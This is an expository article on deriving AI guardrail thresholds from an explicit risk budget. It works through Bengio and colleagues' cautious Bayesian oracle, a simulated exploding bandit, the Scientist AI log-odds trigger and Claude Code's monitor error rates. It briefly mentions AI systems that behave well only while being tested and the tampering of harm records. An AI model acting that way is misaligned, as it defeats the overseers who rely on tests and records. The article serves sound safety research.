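# Setting plausibility and harm thresholds from an explicit risk budget

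## The two thresholds and the budget behind them

An AI guardrail checks an answer or action that an AI system proposes, and either allows or blocks it. Guardrails matter most for agents, which are AI systems that run commands, edit files and send messages without a person approving every step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a guardrail of this kind for Claude Code, a programming agent. A separate model reads each proposed command that could do real damage, and blocks it if it looks dangerous or goes beyond what the user authorised.

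Developers also test AI systems before release. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes these tests as spot checks. A failed test proves that something is wrong, but passing is much weaker evidence that the system is safe, because it may meet untested conditions in use, or may have recognised the test and behaved well only while being tested. A guardrail that runs at every step at least checks the action about to be taken.

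The guardrails discussed here block an action if any sufficiently plausible theory of the world makes harm too likely. One threshold sets how plausible a theory must be to count, and the other sets how likely harm must be under that theory for the action to be blocked. Most of the difficulty is in justifying one pair of thresholds over another.

### Theories and their weights

A theory here is one complete hypothesis about how the world produces what we observe, including how likely a given action is to cause harm. For example, engineers and managers had rival theories about the space shuttle's safety. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's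 rate, he remarked, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one.

Suppose an outsider gives management's theory a weight of 0.90 and the engineers' theory 0.10 before seeing any data. These are the prior weights. Bayes' rule multiplies each one by the probability of the observed data under that theory, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior weights. Twenty-four safe flights would lower the engineers' weight only from 0.10 to about 0.08, since a safe flight is almost as probable under their theory (0.99) as under management's (0.99999). A single lost shuttle would then raise it to about 0.99, because a loss is a thousand times as probable if the engineers are right.

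So a good record provides little evidence about a rare danger until the danger occurs. Just before the loss, our outsider could take a weighted average of the two forecasts and get a risk of about 1 in 1,200. If the engineers are right, the true risk is twelve times that, and the outsider couldn't tell from the average.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, make the point with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Averaging their harm forecasts can understate a danger if the correct member sees it but most of the others miss it. Using the highest forecast avoids this, because the true risk cannot be higher. In practice, the theories are not equally plausible, and for almost any action someone can construct a theory that predicts disaster. A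 guardrail that counted every theory would block almost everything, so it has to drop those with too little posterior weight.

The *plausibility threshold*, α, determines which theories the guardrail considers. Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by weight, from highest to lowest, and include a theory in the *plausible set* if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail takes the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set gives, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds the *harm threshold*, C.

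The relative rule has a practical advantage over a flat minimum weight because it always admits the heaviest theory. If a hundred theories each had a weight of 0.01, a flat minimum of 0.05 would exclude them all and leave the guardrail with no forecast. The relative rule with α at 0.05 would admit twenty of them, though the choice of which twenty would be arbitrary because they are tied. A theorem also links α to the chance that the true theory stays in the plausible set.

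Nobody can list every theory that bears on a real agent's next command, so a working version would need a learned approximation to the posterior. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor to learn this approximation, with a guardrail that withholds an output if the predicted harm is too high. The two thresholds are easier to understand in a case small enough to work by hand.

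### Three theories about one deletion

Suppose a programming agent wants to delete a database that looks like a leftover test copy. The database may be a scratch copy that nobody needs, a test copy that some colleagues still share, or the live database under a misleading name.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Weight ÷ (own weight + weight of likelier theories) |
|---|---|---|---|
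| Scratch copy | 0.90 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Shared copy | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.091 |
| Live database | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.01 ÷ 1.00 = 0.01 |

The weighted average of the harm forecasts is 0.0009 + 0.0009 + 0.006 = 0.0078. With a harm threshold of C = 0.02, a guardrail that used the average would allow the deletion.

The cautious guardrail's decision depends on how α compares with the values in the last column. At α = 0.05, the scratch-copy and shared-copy theories pass and the live-database theory does not. The worst plausible forecast is then 0.01, which is under C, so the guardrail allows the deletion. At α = 0.005, all three theories pass, the worst plausible forecast rises to 0.60, and the guardrail blocks the deletion. The evidence, the theories and the harm threshold are the same in both cases, so the change in α alone changes the decision.

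Allowing and blocking lead to different kinds of error. If the posterior weights are accurate, then out of 10,000 such deletions the database is a scratch copy in 9,000 cases, a shared copy in 900 and live in 100. Allowing all of them causes 9 harms among the scratch copies, 9 among the shared copies and 60 among the live databases, 78 in total. These are missed harms, and most come from the theory that α = 0.05 excluded. Blocking all 10,000 prevents the 78 harms but also stops 9,922 harmless deletions, about 127 for every harm prevented. This is overcaution, in which the guardrail blocks harmless actions because it greatly overestimates the probability of harm. For a scratch copy, its estimate of 0.60 is 600 times the true figure. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems and ask whether anyone can limit how much it hampers the agent.

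Over many deletions, the average of 0.0078 is the rate of harm to expect, so someone who trusts the weights and cares only about the long-run total has no reason to prefer the cautious rule. The case for caution is stronger if the weights are doubtful, or if a single harm would be so bad that a low average doesn't make the risk acceptable. It is also stronger for an agent that keeps acting on the same mistaken belief, such as one that repeatedly deletes live databases because it takes them for scratch copies.

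It is hard to choose α by judgment because α does not correspond to anything people have intuitions about, and its effect depends on how someone divided up the theories. The live-database theory has a weight of 0.01, and the harm if the database is live is 0.60. At α = 0.008 the theory passes, and the guardrail blocks the deletion. If someone splits the theory into two versions with a weight of 0.005 each, one in which a colleague renamed the database and one in which a settings file points to the wrong server, neither version passes and the guardrail allows the deletion, even though the total probability and the harm have not changed. A harm threshold is easier to understand, but 0.02 is as arbitrary as 0.01 or 0.05 until somebody says how much harm is acceptable.

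Guardrails in use face the same trade-off even when they have no explicit α or C. The Claude Code guardrail has two stages that read the same input and differ only in their final instruction, which acts as a threshold would. The first stage is told to lean towards blocking. On its own, it blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. The second stage is told to reason carefully, and it reconsiders only what the first has flagged. Together, the two stages block only 0.4% of harmless actions but miss 17% of dangerous ones, though the 17% is a rough figure because it comes from just 52 real cases.

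Anthropic judged whether 17% was acceptable by comparing it with the alternative. It was a clear improvement for users who had switched off all permission prompts, but arguably a step back for those who read every command with care. Later evidence suggests that few users read that carefully. In a study that Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command in the middle of their work. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the guardrail blocked 89%. These results are a good reason to prefer the guardrail to a tired user, but they don't establish a limit on how many dangerous commands can acceptably get through.

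Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, see the same gap across the field. Developers write a guardrail's instructions by hand and freeze them, with no procedure for choosing them to meet an explicit level of risk. They also argue against minimising the average error, since a missed attack can expose a whole system while a wrongly blocked request mostly annoys a user. They propose first fixing the highest acceptable rate of missed attacks, then letting through as much harmless traffic as that limit permits.

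### What a budget has to state

A limit of this sort is a *risk budget*, ε, the total harm that those responsible have agreed to accept. A figure such as "one in a thousand" becomes a budget only when it has a unit, such as per action, per task or per year, and a definition of the harm it counts.

A harm threshold can allow much more risk when it applies to each action rather than to the whole task. Bengio and colleagues note that if every action carries a 0.1 probability of harm, the probability of harm at some point in a run of 25 actions is about 0.93. Even at our stricter threshold of 0.02, 25 independent actions that each just meet it have about a 40% chance of causing harm. Anyone who meant 2% per task but wrote 2% per action has accepted about twenty times the intended risk for a task of that length. One remedy is the method in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026), which checks each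 step's estimated risk against what is left of the budget for the whole workflow and looks for a different action if the step would exceed it.

Older industries include a unit of exposure in their risk limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. A year has 8,760 hours, so the upper nuclear limit is about 1 in 88 million per hour. The aviation limit is therefore about 11 times stricter, not 100,000 times, as it would seem if the units were ignored. Even then, the limits cover different harms, since one applies to the loss of safe flight in an aircraft and the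 other to a risk of death from a plant.

Harm needs a careful definition for an AI agent because the things that can go wrong vary so much in severity. When Anthropic graded the severity of real Claude Code sessions on a scale from 0 to 10, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. A budget of one harm per thousand tasks would be far too strict for overwriting scratch files and far too loose for leaking source code.

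Definitions of harm at the scale of whole AI companies are now fairly common, but they rarely come with probabilities. California SB 53 (2025), a law on large AI developers, defines catastrophic risk by the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The risk has to be "foreseeable and material", but the law doesn't define those words with a probability or a time period, so it supplies about half of what a risk budget needs. Company policies also leave out these probabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on both the likelihood and the severity of the harm a company will accept, and observes that AI companies did not seem to use such limits. They relied instead on capability thresholds, which trigger precautions once a model can do certain things.

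A year and a half later, little had changed. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, reviewed the published safety policies of twelve developers and found none that stated a risk tolerance combining severity and probability. OpenAI, for instance, counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without a stated tolerance still sets one implicitly through its choice of precautions. Outsiders can't examine this implicit tolerance or notice if it loosens.

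Even a complete budget does not determine α and C by itself. A budget of one harmful deletion per hundred, counted across all the deletions in our example, permits this one, since 0.0078 is below 0.01. If the budget has to hold even when the database turns out to be live, it rules the deletion out. Developers could get from the budget to the thresholds in four ways. First, they can use a theorem to work out how low α must be for the true theory to stay in the plausible set with a chosen probability. Second, where there is no usable list of theories, they can use held-out data (labelled cases kept out of training) to find the cut-off that keeps harm within the budget. Third, they can calculate C directly from how bad each of the two errors is, by finding the probability of harm at which blocking and allowing have the same expected loss. Fourth, they can adjust either threshold to the stakes,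 on the view that a worse outcome calls for a lower limit on its probability, or for taking less plausible theories of it seriously.

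## A simulated bandit: both thresholds from one budget

Bengio and colleagues (Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2025) derive α from the prior weight of the true theory and the acceptable chance of failure. Their theorem covers agents whose actions affect what they observe next, as most agents' actions do. They tried it on a simulated bandit with few enough theories to calculate every posterior weight exactly. Together, the theorem and the bandit are enough to turn a risk budget into values for α and C, although the paper did not start from one.

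### Why the true theory keeps its weight

The proof tracks the inverse of the true theory's posterior weight. In the shuttle example, the outsider gives the engineers' theory (one loss in 100 flights) a prior weight of 0.10, so the inverse starts at 10. If the engineers are right, a safe flight has a probability of 0.99; it lowers the weight to about 0.0991 and raises the inverse to about 10.09. A loss has a probability of 0.01; it raises the weight to about 0.991 and lowers the inverse to about 1.01. The average inverse after one flight is therefore 0.99 × 10.09 + 0.01 × 1.01, which, apart from rounding, is still 10.

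This holds for any set of theories. Let w be the current weight of the true theory, p(z) the probability it gives to the next observation z, and m(z) the average probability that all the theories give to z, weighted by their posterior weights. Bayes' rule makes the new weight w × p(z) ÷ m(z), so its inverse is m(z) ÷ (w × p(z)). To find the expected value of this inverse, we multiply it by p(z), the real probability of seeing z, and sum over every z that can really occur. The p(z) cancels, which leaves the sum of m(z) ÷ w. Since the m(z) for these observations add up to at most 1, the result is at most 1 ÷ w, the inverse we started with. A quantity that never grows in expectation is a *supermartingale*. The observations don't have to be independent, because p and m can depend on everything that has happened so far, including the agent's own actions.

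By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance that a non-negative quantity of this kind ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. In the betting terms of *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025), a gambler who makes only fair bets has at most an even chance of ever doubling their money. If the chance were higher, the gambler could profit on average from fair bets by stopping once their money doubled. With k = 1/δ, the inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the inverse never exceeds 1/δ times its starting value, so the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight.

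The relative rule compares a theory's weight with α times a combined weight that cannot exceed 1, so any theory with a weight of at least α passes. If α is below δ × (prior weight of the truth), the true theory therefore stays in the plausible set at every check in the run, however many there are, with probability at least 1 − δ. While it is in the set, the highest harm forecast there is at least the true probability of harm for any action the agent proposes.

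For the shuttle outsider, a δ of 0.05 would put α just under 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. The guarantee fails only if misleading data push the engineers' theory below that threshold, which would take 309 safe flights in a row. If the engineers are right, such a run has a probability of about 4.5%, close to the 5% allowed. Bengio and colleagues show that no tighter bound holds in general. In their example, the first observation is certain under a false theory but has a probability of only δ under the true one, and the two theories agree about everything afterwards. If that observation occurs, the true theory loses nearly all its weight and no later evidence restores it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had already proved a version of the theorem for a system that learns to imitate a demonstrator.

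### A shortcut for independent data

If observations are independent draws from the same distribution, the guardrail can use a simpler rule without α. It multiplies each theory's posterior weight by its harm forecast, finds the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's forecast. If the theories are also distinct, the true theory's weight tends towards 1, so it eventually becomes and remains the largest. From then on, any theory with a larger product than the true one must have a higher harm forecast, so the guardrail no longer underestimates the risk.

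In the database example, the products are 0.0009 for the scratch copy, 0.0009 for the shared copy and 0.006 for the live database. The rule picks the live-database theory, forecasts a risk of 0.60 and blocks the deletion. But nobody can tell from the data whether the true theory has taken the lead for good, and until it has, raising one theory's harm probability can make the guardrail less cautious. Suppose the scratch-copy theory gave a harm probability of 0.01 instead of 0.001. Its product would rise to 0.009, so the rule would pick it and the guardrail would allow the deletion on a forecast of 0.01.

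An agent's data are rarely independent, because what it learns changes what it does next. Bengio and colleagues prove a version of the product rule that doesn't require independence, but it divides the largest product by δ times the prior weight of the true theory, which often makes the bound too large to be useful. If 1,024 theories have equal weight, δ is 0.005 and one theory puts the risk at 0.5, the upper bound on the probability of harm is 100 or more.

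### The exploding bandit

The simulated machine is a *bandit*: an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options, called arms, without knowing their average rewards. Each arm has ten features that are either on or off. The simulation sets them at random at the start of an episode and shows them to the agent. A hidden list, also set at random, determines which of the ten features count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that are on and count, and each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

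There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists, and each one is a theory. The agent weights them equally at first and updates the weights after every pull. It tends to choose arms with a higher expected reward, with some randomness. Pulling one arm also gives evidence about the others, because arms share features.

If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. Otherwise, an episode lasts for up to 25 pulls. Bengio and colleagues wanted a conflict between what the user asks for and what is safe, such as a business might face between profit and safety, so a high reward is itself the danger. They set the limit at the average reward to expect from the best of the ten arms, which works out at about 4.1. With the limit there, an arm's average reward determines its risk:

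| Arm's average reward | Probability of an explosion per pull |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00002 |
| 1 | 0.0009 |
| 2 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.81 |

Bengio and colleagues compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, with several values of C. The first applied the theorem and took the highest forecast in the plausible set, and they tried it with different values of α. The second used the product rule, although its assumptions don't hold here. The third used the weighted average of all the forecasts. The fourth used the true probability of an explosion, to show what a perfectly informed guardrail could achieve. An episode ended whenever a guardrail rejected all ten arms.

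The results for the theorem's guardrail depended heavily on α. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected an arm, and explosions were frequent. The extra risk earned more reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 explosions started to end episodes so early that the reward fell. With α close to 0, it rejected almost every arm, so explosions were rare and rewards were low, even at the larger values of C. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like the averaging guardrail, sometimes with less reward and more explosions and sometimes the reverse. The product rule was about as cautious as the theorem's guardrail with a low α. The averaging guardrail had no explosions at small values of C but many at larger ones, and it generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.

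A low α is so restrictive because, if every theory counts, there is always one in which all of an arm's active features raise its reward. The guardrail therefore treats each arm as if it had its highest possible average reward. At C = 0.1 it can then accept only arms with at most two active features. About 57% of episodes start with no such arm and end before the first pull. The averaging guardrail would initially accept arms with up to four active features. For an arm with four, the highest forecast is 0.45, but all four features raise the reward in only one theory in 16, and the average forecast is about 0.07.

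The comparison also favours averaging, because the agent's prior is exactly right: the simulation draws the hidden list with equal probabilities. Doubt about the weights would strengthen the case for using the highest forecast, but here there is none.

Bengio and colleagues then checked how often the theorem's upper bound held, using 10,000 episodes in which the agent chose arms at random, with no rejections and no explosions. The theorem guarantees that the highest plausible forecast is at least the true risk with probability at least 1 − α ÷ (prior weight of the true theory). With 1,024 equally weighted theories, this probability is 1 − 1,024α, so the theorem guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001. At larger values of α, the bound held much more often than the theorem requires.

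That success rate is misleading, however, because it came mostly from the safer arms. For arms with a true risk of 0.5, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger. We'd expect this when the guardrail uses only a few theories. An arm is that dangerous only if an unusually large number of its active features pay, and under a theory that is wrong about the hidden list, fewer of them will probably pay. A developer who checked only the overall rate could approve a value of α that fails on the dangerous actions the guardrail is meant to stop.

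### What a budget of 1% allows

Suppose those responsible accept a 1% chance of an explosion per episode, so ε = 0.01. An explosion can happen after the true theory has dropped out of the plausible set, which has a probability of at most δ over the whole episode. It can also happen while the true theory is still in the set, but then each pull the guardrail allows has a true risk of at most C. With 25 pulls, the total probability of an explosion is therefore at most δ + 25C.

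Splitting the budget evenly gives δ = 0.005 and 25C = 0.005, so C = 0.0002. The prior weight of the true theory is 1/1,024, so α must be below 0.005 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.0000049. At the start of an episode, every theory has a weight of about 0.00098, 200 times that threshold, so they all pass.

With all 1,024 theories in the plausible set and C at 0.0002, the guardrail accepts an arm only if none of its features are on. A single active feature could bring the average reward to 1, which carries a risk of 0.0009, above C. About 99% of episodes have no arm without active features, so they end at once. In the other 1%, the agent can keep pulling an arm whose average reward is zero, but this gives it no evidence about the hidden list, so the plausible set never shrinks. The expected reward is therefore zero. Explosions would occur in about 5 in a million episodes, while the budget allows 10,000.

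The cheating guardrail would earn nothing either, so caution about theories doesn't fully explain this result. Even knowing the hidden list, it would reject every arm with an average reward of 1 or more at C = 0.0002. Much of the loss comes from dividing the budget equally among 25 pulls. Someone who knew the hidden list could stay within the same budget by pulling an arm with an average reward of 1 ten times and then stopping, for a total risk of about 0.9% and an average total reward of 10. A guardrail that tracks the remaining budget for a whole task, as in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, could allow this, but a fixed limit per action cannot.

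The even split between δ and C is also a poor choice, because reducing δ only slightly delays the exclusion of rival theories. Once the true theory holds nearly all the weight, a rival drops out only when the data favour the truth by about 205,000 to 1. If the two theories disagree by 1 about an arm's average reward, reaching that ratio takes about 24 pulls of the arm on average, which is nearly a whole episode. Cutting δ from 0.005 to 0.001 adds only about three more pulls, because the evidence needed grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. The freed budget raises C from 0.0002 to 0.00036. That is still too low to admit a useful arm in this bandit, but by the same reasoning it would be better to give most of the budget to C in a longer task with a wider range of risks.

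At the other extreme, C = 0.1 would allow the 93% chance of harm over 25 actions mentioned earlier, although no arm in this bandit has a risk of exactly 0.1. The riskiest arm with a true risk under that limit has an average reward of 2, and pulling it 25 times gives about a 35% chance of an explosion, which is still about 35 times the budget.

### If the truth is missing or its weight unknown

The theorem is about the weight of the true theory, so the true theory has to be on the list, as it always is in the bandit. Cohen and colleagues concede that including it will often be infeasible for a real agent, since a computer model of a person never matches the person exactly. According to *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025), such a mismatch makes the posterior unreliable or biased.

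Bengio and colleagues illustrate the problem with a fair coin and two theories, one that the coin favours heads and one that it favours tails by the same margin. Suppose the theories give heads a probability of 70% and 30%. Six more tails than heads, which is unremarkable in 100 tosses, would give the second theory over 99% of the weight, but a later surplus of heads would reverse this, and the weights would never settle. If heads stood for harm, a guardrail with α = 0.05 would at times forecast a risk of 0.3 when the true risk was 0.5, and no theory on the list could correct it.

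More data won't necessarily help. With independent observations, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth, but a theory can be close on what the agent has observed and badly wrong about harm. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) shows that a learner whose models are all wrong can settle into stable bad behaviour. In one of its cases, honesty is the only stable outcome if it earns an AI system a clear reward and flattery earns a clear penalty, but it isn't enough for honesty to earn more than flattery. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) cites several repairs for wrong models, including power likelihoods, which can reduce the data's influence on the posterior. These repairs may limit the damage, but they don't add the missing theory to the agent's list.

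Even if the truth is on the list, setting α requires a lower bound on its prior weight. In the bandit, that weight is 1/1,024 by construction. Cohen and colleagues say they can offer no general guidance on estimating it, and it could be tiny. Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, suggests a prior that halves with every extra bit in a theory's description. A theory 100 bits long, about a dozen characters of text, would then have a prior weight of around 10⁻³⁰. With δ = 0.005, the guardrail would initially have to consider every theory up to seven bits longer than the true one, and some of those would very probably predict disaster.

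Raising the prior weight of the truth before α is needed would ease this. Bengio's proposal does so by letting a theory refer to existing human knowledge, so that known science has a short description. Cohen and colleagues suggest collecting data first and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. A single observation can nearly double the weight of the truth if half the theories confidently predict one thing and half another, but that weight hardly changes if each observation excludes only one theory.

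The other method doesn't need the estimate. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, use the same kind of argument but keep a theory in the set as long as its posterior weight is more than δ times its own prior weight. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory then stays in the set at all times, however small its prior weight was. The drawback is that every theory starts in the set, even one with a prior weight of one in a trillion, and stays there until the data have cut its weight by a factor of 1/δ. In the bandit, where all the prior weights are equal, this gives almost the same set as the budget above. With a longer list of theories, it would lead to even more caution about far-fetched disasters.

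Both versions need accurate posterior weights, which nobody can calculate exactly outside a toy case like the bandit. Bengio and colleagues assume an oracle that supplies the posterior. In a forum post introducing the paper, one of them agreed that getting this oracle is the hard part. He described the aim as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

They propose instead using a neural network trained to estimate the posterior, possibly combined with random sampling methods. Bengio points out that more computing power can bring such an estimate closer to the true posterior without more data. To find the most alarming plausible theory quickly, they suggest having the network propose theories, with settings that favour the more probable ones. Since a complete theory of the world would be too large to handle, they also hope to prove bounds for partial theories,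 like the cautious stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong. They would also have the network interpret a written description of harm, representing any ambiguity as several weighted interpretations.

Leaving out a plausible theory is the most serious error. The guardrail can then give a wrong estimate of harm with high confidence, and sampling from the network won't reveal the gap because the network almost never generates the missing theory. Including a false theory may make the guardrail too cautious, but the true theory is still there. To avoid omissions, Bengio suggests searching more widely than the network's own estimates would indicate, and making sure to include every theory in the scientific literature. The low α makes this harder, because with a threshold of 0.0000049, an error of one in 100,000 in a weight is enough to remove the true theory.

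An agent might also learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for that. The 2026 guardrail design from Bengio and colleagues adds a margin for approximation errors, but it defines safety relative to the posterior, so the risk that the posterior is wrong remains.

### Theories that the data cannot separate

False theories eventually lose their weight when the data are independent and the theories are distinct. This isn't guaranteed with an agent's data, because two theories can make the same predictions about everything the agent observes and differ only on something it hasn't tried.

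Keeping both theories in the plausible set is sometimes useful. Bengio and colleagues consider one theory that predicts when harm occurs and another that predicts when the system records it. The two agree as long as the recording works, so their relative weights stay the same. If someone tampered with the records, the data would start to favour the second theory, under which unrecorded harm doesn't count. With a low enough α, both theories are very likely to be in the plausible set until the first recording failure. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt, before the data become misleading.

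Alarming theories that are false can persist in the same way. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct an extreme case for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment. Their "dogmatic" prior gives a large weight to the theory that departing from a particular policy leads to zero reward forever. While the agent follows the policy, the theory matches ordinary experience exactly, so the agent gets no evidence against it. The agent never departs from the policy unless it expects very little reward from continuing. In a bandit, a prior of this kind can keep the agent on any arm with a positive expected reward, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes.

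A guardrail can create this trap without such an extreme prior. If a plausible theory predicts that deleting anything from a certain folder will wipe a company's records, the guardrail blocks every such deletion, so nobody sees a harmless one and the theory keeps its weight. The theorem still holds because the guardrail does not underestimate the risk, but the theorem allows the guardrail to overestimate it indefinitely.

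The usual way to correct a dogmatic prior is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a theory at random according to its posterior weight and acts as if it were true. A guardrail can't rely on exploration, because exploring would mean taking the actions that might cause the harm. Bengio and colleagues instead suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. If the mentor deletes a file from the folder and the records survive, the alarming theory loses its weight without the agent having to take the risk.

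## The 2026 Scientist AI guardrail: a trigger per output and an allowance for the whole system

The bandit's guardrail needed a full list of theories and a lower bound on the prior weight of the true one. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues proposed a guardrail that can work without either. It compares two estimates from a trained predictor: the probability of a named harm if the system releases an output, and the probability of the same harm if the system releases nothing. If the first is too far above the second, the system withholds the output.

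The predictor is the core of Scientist AI, a design from LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio helps to lead. Given a statement such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", it returns the probability that the statement is true. Its training data distinguish facts from claims. For example, a company's announcement that its product is safe counts only as evidence that the company said so (Lu and Bengio, 2026, in *AI Safety*). Ordinary software around the predictor controls what is released.

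LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of working. It then estimates a 30% chance that giving the user this answer would lead to harm, and the system returns no prediction. LawZero calls 30% much too high, but doesn't say how likely harm would be if the user got no answer, which the formal rule also depends on.

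### Log-odds and the trigger

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 0.20 gives odds of 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is about −1.39 in this example. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and lower probabilities have negative log-odds.

The system withholds an output if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by κ or more. (The paper writes κ as α, but it has no connection with the plausibility threshold.) Raising the log-odds by κ multiplies the odds by e^κ, so with κ = ln 2, or about 0.69, the odds must stay below double. The paper gives no value for κ. With ln 2, the limits would be:

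| Probability of harm if the system releases nothing | Limit if it releases the output | Most that the output can add |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0198 | 0.0098 |
| 0.20 | 0.333 | 0.133 |
| 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.005 |

For a rare harm, doubling the odds almost exactly doubles the probability. In the toxin example, the guardrail would withhold the answer only if the background risk (the risk without the answer) was below about 18%. If people who ask this question already had a 25% chance of causing the harm, an answer that raised that chance to 30% would pass.

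### Relative and absolute limits

The 2025 rule from Bengio and colleagues put an absolute limit, C, on the total probability of harm. The 2026 rule counts only the probability of harm that the output adds, measured relative to the background.

Counting only the risk an output adds makes sense when much of the risk already exists. With C = 0.02 and a background risk of 0.20, the older rule would block even an output that lowered the risk to 0.10. Added risk is also generally easier to measure than total risk, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*.

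Measuring added risk relative to the background is harder to reconcile with a budget. Suppose a system releases 10,000 outputs in separate situations, each just under the limit for κ = ln 2. They would add about 1 harm if the background probability is 0.0001, and about 1,300 if it is 0.20. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating added risk in absolute terms because a 5% rise in fatal heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in fatal shark attacks.

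The difference is just as large for a whole society. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the yearly harm that AI adds to cyberattacks with a benchmark of $1 billion, the damage figure that California's SB 53 applies to a single incident. Cybercrime already costs roughly $500 billion a year, so the benchmark is an increase of only 0.2%. The paper's model, which rests on illustrative assumptions, implies that public access to a system as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $67 billion a year. That is 67 times the benchmark but only 13% of the existing cost, so a rule against doubling that cost would permit it. The existing cost is also very uncertain, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so the amount of added harm that the rule would permit is equally uncertain.

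A relative limit works better for very rare harms. If a catastrophe has a background probability of one in a billion, κ = ln 2 keeps its probability below two in a billion, whereas an absolute limit of one in a million per output would let a single output make the catastrophe about a thousand times more likely. Errors shared by both estimates also cancel, so if the predictor underestimates the odds tenfold in both, the difference in log-odds is still right. When harm is already likely, raising its probability from 0.99 to 0.999 is a small absolute increase, but it cuts the chance of avoiding the harm tenfold. The log-odds rise by 2.3, which is more than ln 2, so the guardrail would withhold the output.

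For the rarest harms, though, the 2026 rule amounts to an absolute limit on risk. The paper sets a floor and treats any lower probability as equal to it. Without the floor, a harm that was impossible without the output would have baseline log-odds of minus infinity, and any risk at all would exceed the trigger. Suppose the floor is 0.001 and an output raises the risk from one in a million to 0.0015. The rule treats this as an increase from 0.001 to 0.0015, or 0.41 in log-odds, and lets the output through even though it makes the harm 1,500 times as likely. When the background risk is below the floor, the limit is about twice the floor. Choosing the floor therefore also sets a risk budget, but the paper gives no value for the floor.

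Someone with an absolute budget can convert it into a value of κ if they know the background risk. Suppose an output may add at most 0.001 to the probability of harm. If the background is 0.0001, κ should be 2.4. If it is 0.20, κ should be 0.0062, nearly 400 times smaller, so no single κ would suit both backgrounds.

### What happens to an alarming theory

The 2026 guardrail uses the posterior probability of harm, which is the weighted average of all the forecasts, whereas the 2025 guardrail used the highest forecast in the plausible set. The most similar earlier design is the averaging guardrail in the bandit experiment, although that one had an absolute limit. The original proposal for Scientist AI, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), also compared the probability of harm with a fixed risk tolerance.

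In the database example, the average forecast was 0.0078, and the live-database theory accounted for 0.006 of it. If the background risk is 0.0001 when the agent leaves the database alone, deleting it raises the log-odds by 4.4, so the guardrail blocks the deletion. The live-database theory no longer has to pass a threshold to count. Splitting it into two theories with weights of 0.005 each makes no difference, because together they still contribute 0.006.

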